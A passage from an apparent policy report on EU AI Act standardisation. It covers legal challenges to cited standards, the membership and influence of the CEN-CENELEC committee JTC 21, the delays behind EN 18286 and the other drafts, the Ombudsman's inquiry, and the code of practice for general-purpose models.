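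Under the Commission's position, citing a standard gives the public access to the finished text but not to the record of how the experts wrote it. If a court later has to interpret a clause, the companies whose staff helped to draft it may know why the committee chose the wording, while their opponents do not.

### The delegation objection

The Court's ruling that these texts were part of EU law raised the question of who had authority to write them. Discussion usually starts with *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, under supervision, but not wide discretion that amounted to making policy.

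Critics think some of the AI standards go beyond the technical matters that standards should settle. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, but leaves much of the detail to standards. Suppose a hiring tool is tested on older and younger applicants. It could select the same share of each group or be equally accurate for each, but it often cannot do both when the groups differ in their qualifications. A committee that chooses between these measures is deciding which applicants bear the tool's mistakes, which is a choice about fundamental rights.

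Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, accept that standards can adapt faster than legislation and give companies more certainty. But they worry that CEN and CENELEC must either settle such questions themselves, for which they arguably lack legitimacy, or find a consensus that may not exist. The resulting standards could be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. Colombo and Eliantonio (2017), in *Harmonized technical standards as part of EU law*, had already written of "unresolved legitimacy concerns" after *James Elliott*. The European Parliament also called for stronger control over standards bodies in 2017.

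Defenders of this system reply that the private bodies never have the final say. The advocate general in *James Elliott*, Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, described harmonised standards as a controlled form of delegation. The Commission similarly points out that it checks standards before citing them and that formal objections can follow. It has also instructed CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights. Providers are also not required to use the standards.

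These controls work well when a standard clearly fails to meet a legal requirement, but they are much weaker when the law permits several answers. If a committee picks one defensible measure of fairness over another, the Commission has little in Article 10 to check the choice against, and a formal objection would meet the same difficulty. Either measure would then pass, so the committee would in effect have decided. The drafters could avoid this by letting each provider choose and justify its own measure, but that would give companies the discretion.

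The Court has not struck down a harmonised standard under *Meroni*. In 2014 it let an EU agency restrict short selling in financial markets because legislation closely defined the agency's powers and courts could review its decisions. Defenders of the AI standards can cite that case, although the agency was a public body.

### Who can challenge a cited standard

The obvious target for a lawsuit is the Commission's decision to cite the standard. The Commission used to publish references in the C series of the Official Journal, which carries notices. It now publishes them in the L series, which carries legislation, and cites each standard through a formal decision, which should make the citation easier to challenge in court.

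A member state whose formal objection the Commission rejects can sue in the General Court. Germany did so over standards for wood flooring and sports surfaces, and lost its final appeal in the Court of Justice in 2020. If the European Parliament sued the Commission, it would go directly to the Court of Justice.

Companies and campaign groups face stricter conditions. They can go to the General Court only if the decision directly affects their legal position, and in some circumstances they must also show that it singles them out. People living near the gas network would probably fail this test, and so would a provider that merely dislikes a standard it is free to ignore. A maker of face recognition systems would have a better case if the Commission cited a standard with a restriction that took away its right to assess its own product. A direct challenge must begin within about two months of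 publication, so the deadline for challenging the citation of EN 18286 falls around the turn of the year.

The other route starts in a national court, as the Dutch foundation's case did. The residents could ask the national authority to act against the gas system, sue if it refused, and argue that the Commission should never have cited the standard the developer relied on. The national court cannot annul the citation, but it can refer the question to the Court of Justice. This can take years. The foundation made its request in 2018 and received the Court's second answer in 2026. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin expected the Court to assess the legality of standards more actively. Even so, EU judges usually give the Commission wide latitude on complex technical questions, so a claim that it skipped a required check would be easier to win than a claim that the committee chose a poor test.

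### The American comparison

In the United States, a federal agency can turn a private standard into binding law by naming it in a regulation, a technique called incorporation by reference. Regulated firms must then follow the standard, so it is more binding than a harmonised standard. The agency adopts a particular edition, and later editions have no legal effect until the agency adopts them too. Federal law requires the text to be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, but not necessarily free.

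Public.Resource.Org has also fought over access in the United States, by posting standards incorporated into law on its website. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that this non-commercial posting was fair use, an exception to copyright, but did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. Americans may therefore find the text on a non-profit's website. Europeans have a right to request it from the Commission, but it is less certain that they may share it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* avoids the problem because anyone can download it and works by federal employees have no copyright protection in the United States.

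## Who writes the European AI standards

The membership of JTC 21 matters if the committee can in effect decide which measure of fairness a hiring tool must meet. Engineers cannot apply to it directly because CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France, DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom, and each body appoints its own experts.

### Joining, drafting and voting

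Suppose the gas developer wants the robustness standard to include a sensor test that its system already passes. If its only office is in France, it joins AFNOR, pays a membership fee and asks for a seat on AFNOR's AI committee, called a "mirror committee" because it follows the work of the European one. AFNOR can then appoint one of the developer's engineers to a JTC 21 working group.

The five working groups write the drafts. Their members represent themselves and their employers, not their countries, so an engineer can propose their company's test and any other member can object to it. The convenor, who runs the group, judges whether it has reached consensus. Consensus does not require unanimity, only that no important stakeholder group keeps opposing a substantial point.

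National delegations make the strategic decisions at plenary meetings. Each country's mirror committee agrees on a position, which its delegation must present even if the delegates privately disagree. The national bodies also cast the formal votes on finished drafts. In 2022 the EU amended Regulation 1025/2012 so that only these bodies can adopt standards requested by the Commission, partly to limit the influence of companies from outside Europe.

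The amendment may not have that effect. ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, warned that a larger role for national bodies would split one European discussion into about 30 national ones. A small company cannot take part in all of them, but a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch.

EU law also gives a place to four organisations that represent interests other than big business. They are known as "Annex III organisations", after the part of Regulation 1025/2012 that sets the criteria for them:

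- ANEC, for consumers;
- the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), for workers;
- the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS), for the environment;
- Small Business Standards (SBS), for small and medium-sized firms.

They can send experts to any working group, where they have the same rights as everyone else, according to training slides from CEN and CENELEC (2026). In the main committee they are observers. They can comment on a draft during the public enquiry and the formal vote, but they cannot vote. Instead they may submit an "opinion", which the national bodies can read while the ballot is open. An opinion can embarrass a national body that votes for a weak draft, but cannot stop it from doing so.

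Other groups take part without this status. The European Commission names 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit.

### Two counts of one committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, published the best-known count of JTC 21's members in *Bias baked in*. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. They identified 143 people and reported that 55% came from companies or consultancies.

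| Affiliation | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company employees worked for European firms, most of which had one person each. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms, which tended to send several. The researchers found four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google. Huawei also had four.

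The Commission cites a different count, based on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent the experts in March 2025. It covered their nationality, their gender and the interests they represent. According to the Commission, the answers show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

The two results could describe the same committee, and may differ because of how they count consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with companies, while a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well tick "independent". If all 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had done so, the academics, civil society and independents would number 60 of 143, or 42%. They would pass half if 12 of the remaining 29 people were public officials or independents. Companies would then have 38% of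 the seats, and both results would be true.

Neither classification is obviously right. A consultant may be a retired engineer with no clients in the AI industry, or may work for a large technology company that has no office in the country concerned. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies do pay consultants to represent them in this way. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, and participants at meetings hear only each person's name and country.

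Experts from SBS are also hard to classify. They speak for businesses, so a count of industry experts could reasonably include them, but EU law treats SBS as a counterweight to large firms.

Both counts also depend on what people chose to report. The Observatory seems too confident in seeing no reason to expect a bias in who mentions JTC 21 on LinkedIn. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a good reason to advertise membership, a civil servant has much less, and a company's lobbyist might prefer to keep quiet. The questionnaire is also biased if people who care about inclusiveness were more likely to answer it, and the Commission gave no response rate.

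The size of the committee is unclear. The Commission told the Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. The plenary meeting in Stavanger in May 2025 had over 160 participants, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,000, apparently because it includes experts in the national bodies. The Observatory's sample could cover about 70% of the people who write the standards if there are 200 of them, or about 14% if there are 1,000.

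The Commission's statements are inconclusive. In January 2025 it acknowledged to the Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The questionnaire went out two months later, and the membership is unlikely to have changed so quickly. Different categories or a low response rate would better explain the difference.

No list of the experts' affiliations has been published, though one would resolve most of this. The committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission says it cannot see any other affiliation there. The questionnaire results are on the same platform, behind a login. When the Observatory asked whether the lack of minutes and participant lists allowed for democratic control, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct as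 a safeguard of transparency. That code commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation" of others when they use information from outside the official minutes, unless those people consent. The rule is narrower than the Observatory's article suggests, and it does not stop experts from naming their own employers. But one participant told the Observatory that the confidentiality rules seemed too broad to let them discuss even who was on the committee.

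The evidence is better at national level, where some bodies publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the AI committees in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Civil society had 4% in France and two of 89 members in the United Kingdom. These lists do not depend on LinkedIn, and they describe the committees that decide how their countries vote, so they are probably better evidence of who controls the outcome than either count of JTC 21. However, they cover only three of CEN's 34 countries, and the bodies that publish their lists may not be typical.

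### From seats to influence

A majority of seats matters less when experts from different companies disagree, as they often do. Small European firms want clear rules they can follow cheaply. According to Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones.

Colleagues from the same company are much less likely to disagree with each other. An expert told the Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending their own employer's comments. Since the convenor looks for sustained opposition, a company with people in several delegations can make its objection look widespread.

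Far fewer people write the standards than appear on the committee lists. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, a few well-prepared experts could shape a draft whatever the committee's overall balance, which could also help a trade union or consumer group with one very good expert. The fast-track procedure that CEN and CENELEC adopted for the AI standards probably strengthens this effect because it relies on small drafting groups.

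Taking part requires money and time. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and one non-profit participant needed nine months to get access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting feedback from unions while attending the meetings was a full-time job. The workload is heavy enough that JTC 21 issued a paper on managing stress, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025).

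In the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of 14 member states said they had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part in national standards work.

The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000, ETUC €366,000 and SBS €1.65 million. The Commission says these grants offset most of the organisations' costs. But the money covers all their work on standards, including those for toys and batteries, and the total of about €4.2 million is small compared with the budgets of the largest technology companies. Even if the grants cover most of the cost of the organisations' current work, that work may not be enough.

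Posts are shared more evenly than money. SBS, an organisation for small firms, convenes Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The convenor judges whether there is consensus, which makes the post one of the most powerful in the programme. ETUC and ANEC jointly chair the inclusiveness task group, and ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly observes.

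Large companies hold posts too. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed, but they can influence the committee's decision and choose how hard to argue for it. Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Hosting or sponsoring a plenary gives a company time with the delegates, but it is poor evidence that the company changed a draft.

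### Did any draft change?

The clearest documented dispute was over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard that the Commission later judged unsuitable for the AI Act. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the ISO/IEC committee said that American technology companies pushed hard to adopt it as the European quality management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited the ISO text was also JTC 21's editor for the European one. The experts eventually agreed to go through the ISO standard line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest, and this produced EN 18286.

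The companies that wanted the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not get it. The same expert described a similar dispute over the ISO definition of risk, which would have let firms balance people's rights against opportunity and profit. The Commission rejected that definition for the AI Act too. The largest companies' influence was limited in both cases, but the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the quality management work by more than a year, and some of the Observatory's anonymous sources suspected that the delay was deliberate.

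Both disputes were about a conflict between an international text and the AI Act, which is what the Commission checks for. That check gives much less protection when the Act leaves a choice open, as it does between measures of bias, so the disputes don't show that the system reliably corrects for industry's influence.

Outsiders also cannot easily trace smaller changes, such as how the draft of EN 18286 got its optional annex on consulting people whose rights are at stake. Civil society experts may have persuaded a reluctant group to include it, or they may have asked for a binding requirement and settled for the annex. The working documents would show which, but CEN and CENELEC do not make them available outside the bodies that take part.

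Some of the influence on JTC 21's standards comes earlier, when ISO and IEC write the texts that JTC 21 uses as a starting point. In late 2024 more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones. The Observatory could identify an editor for seven of those, and six of those editors worked for companies. ETUC and the other three Annex III organisations have no automatic right to attend ISO/IEC meetings, and attending would require roughly twice the resources, Dornier said.

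The expert who sat on both committees also thought lobbying explained why so many ISO/IEC provisions were recommendations and not requirements. A recommendation cannot support a presumption of conformity, so JTC 21 has to turn it into a requirement or write something new. Industry can then argue that the European text departs from an agreed international standard, and whoever wants the stricter wording has to persuade the rest of the committee.

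### Why industry is in the room

The Commission defends industry's presence, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people, many of whom work for companies, and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. It also says that societal organisations are clearly better represented in work on AI standards than in other areas of product safety.

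Much of this is right. An engineer who has run gas control systems knows which sensor faults occur, and which tests take minutes and which take weeks. Without that engineer, a committee could easily write a requirement that is impossible to meet or, worse, too weak to exclude any system. Companies are also more likely to follow a standard they helped write.

The argument is weaker on questions that technical knowledge cannot settle. An engineer can estimate how often a hiring tool will reject qualified older applicants under each measure of fairness, but engineers know no better than trade unions or the applicants how many such rejections are acceptable. Separating the two kinds of question within a working group may help, but a draft clause usually settles both at once. A threshold of 30 seconds for a gas alarm, for example, reflects both how fast the sensors respond and how much risk the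 neighbours should bear.

The need for expertise also does not justify secrecy. The Commission rejected the Observatory's proposal to apply the rules for Commission expert groups to JTC 21, because experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but publishing each expert's employer would not exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need to be assessed, though it is hard to see how a list of names and employers would reduce sales of standards.

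### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It asked for public affiliations for the experts, a duty on consultants to name their clients, public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman questioned the Commission's claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this claim hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*. She also asked to inspect a list of the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it accepted its duty to monitor but had no data on affiliations. In April she wrote that important questions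 about transparency remained open, and asked for a meeting about how the Commission could legally demand more of it.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

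In this decision, the Ombudsman cleared the Commission's conduct but did not endorse either count of JTC 21 or find that the committee is balanced. She has no power over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, and her suggestions do not bind the Commission. The Observatory's main demand, that affiliations be made public, therefore depends on whether the Commission chooses to press for it.

The Commission has some leverage over CEN and CENELEC because it writes the standardisation requests and the EU helps to fund both bodies. A future request could go beyond the six-monthly reports and ask them to publish the number of experts by type of employer, with a separate line for consultants and their clients. They could do this without revealing who said what in a meeting, which experts have the best reason to keep confidential.

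In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider changes to the EU's rules on standards, which would help more small firms take part (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute. That could bring in useful expertise, but many of these are industry consortia made up mostly of companies, and the four Annex III organisations would have to find the staff to follow their work too.

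## Why the European AI standards came late

On 22 May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act. It cited the first one, EN 18286, on 14 October 2026, about 18 months after its original deadline for the whole set. In the meantime, the EU postponed the rules that the standards are supposed to support.

### From the first request to the first citation

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021, so the committee had existed for almost two years when the request arrived. The first deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and a month later CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about "significant delays". The Commission reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems. The April deadline passed without a finished standard.

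On 23 June 2025 the European Commission replaced its request for standards with one that matched the final text of the AI Act. The new deadline was 31 August, ten weeks away. The standards bodies had two months just to submit an updated work programme, so the date can hardly have been a serious estimate of when they would finish, and they missed it too.

That autumn the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their committees, adopted emergency measures. The working group on quality management agreed unanimously on its draft on 14 October, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and the public enquiry opened two weeks later.

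According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft failed the enquiry on both measures of approval, the number of national members in favour and the population they represent, and drew 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each, and the working group set aside five days in London in March 2026 for experts who disputed the answers. The revised text passed its formal vote in June. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission cited it three months later, according to Digital Policy Alert.

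Roughly 41 months passed between request and citation. Most of that time went on drafting, and 29 months had passed before the enquiry opened and national bodies could vote on the text. The enquiry, revision and formal vote took another eight months, and the Commission's final check took three.

### Where the other standards stand

On 21 October 2026, all the other standards in the request were still in development. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, show what stage each draft had reached in July. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

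| Subject | Draft | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry due to close on 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry due to close on 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry due to close on 20 August 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |
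| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, after a planned enquiry in February 2026 |

The table does not include accuracy and robustness, the subjects that matter most to the gas developer. In February they formed the second part of EN 18229, and the working group was about to send that draft to the Commission. By July the second part covered transparency, and no European draft on the Luxembourg list covered accuracy or robustness in general. The list includes only major projects, so the work may continue under another number. A narrower draft on measuring the accuracy of computer vision systems, prEN 18281, had finished its enquiry.

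EN 18286 took almost nine months to go from the end of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the Commission would cite the standards on risk management and cybersecurity in late April 2027 and the one on logging in May. If the enquiries on datasets and bias opened in September and lasted twelve weeks, those standards would follow around the end of August 2027. Providers would then have three months to adopt them before the rules for listed high-risk uses begin. Drafts that pass their enquiry at the first attempt could move faster, but a failed vote on any draft might use up the remaining time.

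The request expires on 28 February 2027. If the remaining standards moved at the pace of EN 18286, the Commission would not have cited any of them by then, and CEN and CENELEC would not have adopted those on datasets and bias. Because a harmonised standard must be based on a request, the Commission will probably need to extend this one or replace it, as it did in 2025.

### Why the drafting took so long

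The experts started work before the law was final. The first request for standards was based on the Commission's 2021 proposal, which Parliament and the member states then changed. Even after the Act was in force, the Commission's Joint Research Centre was still explaining the "key characteristics expected from upcoming standards" in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The experts then waited until June 2025 for the new request, but it kept the same ten subjects and, according to its preamble, the same technical content. The changing law must have forced some redrafting, but it probably does not explain most of the 18-month delay.

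The drafters and the European Commission also disagreed about how detailed the requirements should be, as the February 2025 review showed 21 months after the request. Later that year, officials asked for so many improvements to the cybersecurity draft that its drafters began a "comprehensive redrafting exercise", as ETUC reported in December. The Commission now checks every draft before its enquiry, which should catch defects before national bodies vote but adds a step. The working group planned to send the drafts on datasets and bias to the Commission by 15 June, and the enquiry was not expected until September.

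European committees normally save time by adopting international standards, but they could do so much less than usual for AI. JTC 21 turned down joint development with ISO/IEC for two key standards, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), and the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the quality management work by more than a year. JTC 21 does share an ISO/IEC-led project on logging, which ETUC expects to support the Act's article on record-keeping "at least in part". JTC 21 is also writing its own logging standard.

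JTC 21 is also unusually large. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith called it the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the standards community had seen. Its spring 2025 inclusiveness survey went to 195 eligible participants and 146 replied, so a low response rate does not explain why its results differ from Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

Size matters because the committee works by consensus, and any expert who dislikes the editor's answer to a comment can file a "reconsideration request", which the group then has to discuss. The risk management draft attracted more than 400 of these requests. By November 2025 the group had dealt with the clauses on definitions and on the risk management system, but was still working through the clause on the risk management process.

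Commission officials gave a different explanation at the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen that month, blaming the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people had registered for the meeting, but that did not mean enough people were writing the standards. In December the group working on datasets was asking for more contributions, and the editorial team for the conformity assessment standard had needed a new start. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions a fellowship programme for digital standards in general that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, or less than €8,000 each. The Commission also gives CEN and CENELEC grants that can pay for outside experts.

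The late law, the size of the committee and the consensus rules affected all the drafts, so they cannot explain why some are much further behind than others. Smith's explanation, that the Commission asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art", can account for the difference. The quality management standard was finished first, despite the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. Its drafters could borrow from a long tradition of quality standards and did not have to settle how to measure anything about an AI system. The drafts on datasets and bias, which require such measurements, are among the last. More money and stricter deadlines would therefore only partly reduce the delays.

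The Commission's timetable was also optimistic. It allowed less than two years to write standards on ten subjects while the law was still unfinished, although the EU had seen similar delays in other fields. Smith mentions a revision of the European cement standard that has been under way for over a decade. He also says that nearly all manufacturers covered by the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment had to plan for assessment by a notified body until the EU cited a suitable standard in 2025. Providers of biometric AI could soon be in the same position.

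### The fast track and its critics

On 30 September 2025, in the first of two emergency steps, the technical boards stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the working groups have dealt with the comments.

The second step, two weeks later, was more controversial. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts who were already active, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would receive these texts only "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote if its enquiry vote was positive. In that case, comments from the enquiry would be left for the next edition. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

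Some experts in the working groups raised concerns, ETUC reported, and Smith described "heated debates" about working methods, participation rules and governance. These reactions are understandable, because an expert who has spent two years on a draft could see someone else finish it, and trade unions and consumer groups would lose their last chance to submit an opinion on the text.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the package as exceptional and temporary. The two bodies consulted the Annex III organisations before deciding. Every draft still goes to its working group, and the enquiry remains open to everyone. Work on the next edition, including the postponed comments, would begin immediately after publication. The chair of JTC 21 drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

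The small drafting group is easier to defend, because drafting took most of the time and few people were writing anyway. Skipping the formal vote is riskier, as the history of EN 18286 shows. Its working group approved the draft unanimously, but the national bodies then rejected it. If the draft had narrowly passed, CEN and CENELEC could have published it and left all 1,288 comments for a later edition. The Commission would still have checked the text before citing it, but if it had approved, providers would have gained a presumption of conformity from a standard with known faults that had not been fixed. The formal vote came less than five months after the enquiry closed, and the working group needed part of that time to improve the text.

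### How the delay moved the law

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus, to tie the start of these rules to the availability of standards and other support. Providers would have had to comply only once that support was in place, or by a final cut-off date at the latest.

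Parliament and the member states kept the delay but dropped its link to the standards. The regulation sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

The main arguments for waiting are cost and consistency. Without standards, 27 national authorities may judge providers' own solutions differently, and small firms have the fewest lawyers to help them prepare. The European Union cited the extra cost of complying without standards as a reason for the postponement. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, so some delay might have been hard to avoid even if JTC 21 had finished on time.

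The objection is that private organisations ended up setting the pace of public law. The AI Act can apply without any standards, yet when two private bodies missed their deadlines, people applying for jobs through high-risk hiring tools lost 16 months of legal protection. Some companies that got the extra time employ experts on the committee. Even if nobody slowed the work on purpose, a company that wants more time should not be able to get it by prolonging an argument about a draft.

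The delay will affect some systems for much longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the rules begin, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting them. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that is exempt because the first copy was sold in November 2027. Under the original timetable, that tool would have had to comply.

The Commission, a public institution, shares responsibility for the delay with the private standards bodies. The legislators blamed late "common specifications, and alternative guidance" as well as late standards. The Commission could have written the specifications and guidance itself, but it chose to keep waiting for JTC 21.

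Fixed dates are the better solution, because a company now gains nothing under the Act by prolonging the drafting of the standards. However, the rules may start before the standards are ready, a risk that the Commission's proposal was meant to reduce. The legislators told the Commission to have support measures in place "in due time" but did not say what happens if it does not. They have already moved the dates once, and companies that are unprepared in autumn 2027 will surely ask them to do it again.

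## The code of practice that stands in for standards on frontier models

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not its rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. No harmonised standard supports those rules. Most leading developers rely instead on a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in less than a year.

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. It requires technical documentation, information for companies that build products on the model, a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model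 belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model, and the hardware behind it, with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk may remain.

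### Three ways to show compliance

Suppose the gas developer built its control system on a larger company's general-purpose model, which has systemic risk. The larger company knows that an amateur might use the model to break into industrial control systems, so it has trained the model to refuse requests for help with this. It now has to show that this training is enough. It deals directly with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and doesn't need a notified body.

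No cited harmonised standard currently covers this risk. If one did, the company would run the tests in the standard and keep the results, and the AI Office would have to presume that the company had met the obligations the standard covers. If the company's testers got past the safeguards only occasionally, and only with expert help, the AI Office would have to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

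The company can instead follow the code of practice. It must then show the AI Office that it does what the code requires, for example that it tested the model's hacking ability and compared the results with limits it had set beforehand. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether providers keep to the code. But the AI Office need not presume that a company following the code complies with the law, because the Commission says this presumption is "unique to harmonised standards". If the same tests were inconclusive, the AI Office could treat the company's adherence as evidence and still ask for more. It would presumably have to establish a breach before fining the company.

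The last option is to use "alternative adequate means". The company must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with the code's, which makes the code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. It also warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the AI Office may in practice expect measures comparable to the code's, although holding these companies to the code itself would undermine its voluntary nature.

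### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office opened the drafting of the code in September 2024. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text and had incorporated three rounds of feedback by the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

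Campaigners and companies both complained about the process. Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers, while campaigners objected that the developers had better access, and both complaints can be true. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that the developers had their own workshops with the chairs. About 350 other organisations were limited to working groups and crowded plenary meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. The AI Office gave civil society a workshop only after the third draft, when, one participant recalled, officials said that only minor changes were possible.

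There is some evidence that this access mattered. In papers they submitted, Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft removed it from the list of risks that every provider had to assess. The draft also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated, but it does not prove that their papers caused the change.

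The companies did not get every change they wanted. The final code requires providers of models with systemic risk to seek independent outside evaluation in most circumstances, which the drafters had considered dropping. Outsiders can at least trace these changes by comparing the published drafts, which they cannot do for most of JTC 21's work.

Corporate Europe Observatory also criticised the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Sources said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. The investigation found no example of a slanted summary, though one could influence a draft without anyone noticing.

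On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, also endorsed the code. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a report from a civil society project, the Commission accepted the lack of formal performance indicators because it considered the code's reporting commitments adequate for now. The Act also allows a stronger form of approval, an implementing act that gives a code "general validity" across the EU. The Commission's opinion is not an implementing act, so it did not give the code this status, although Latham & Watkins describe the code as already having it. The Commission can reassess the code later.

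### Who signed

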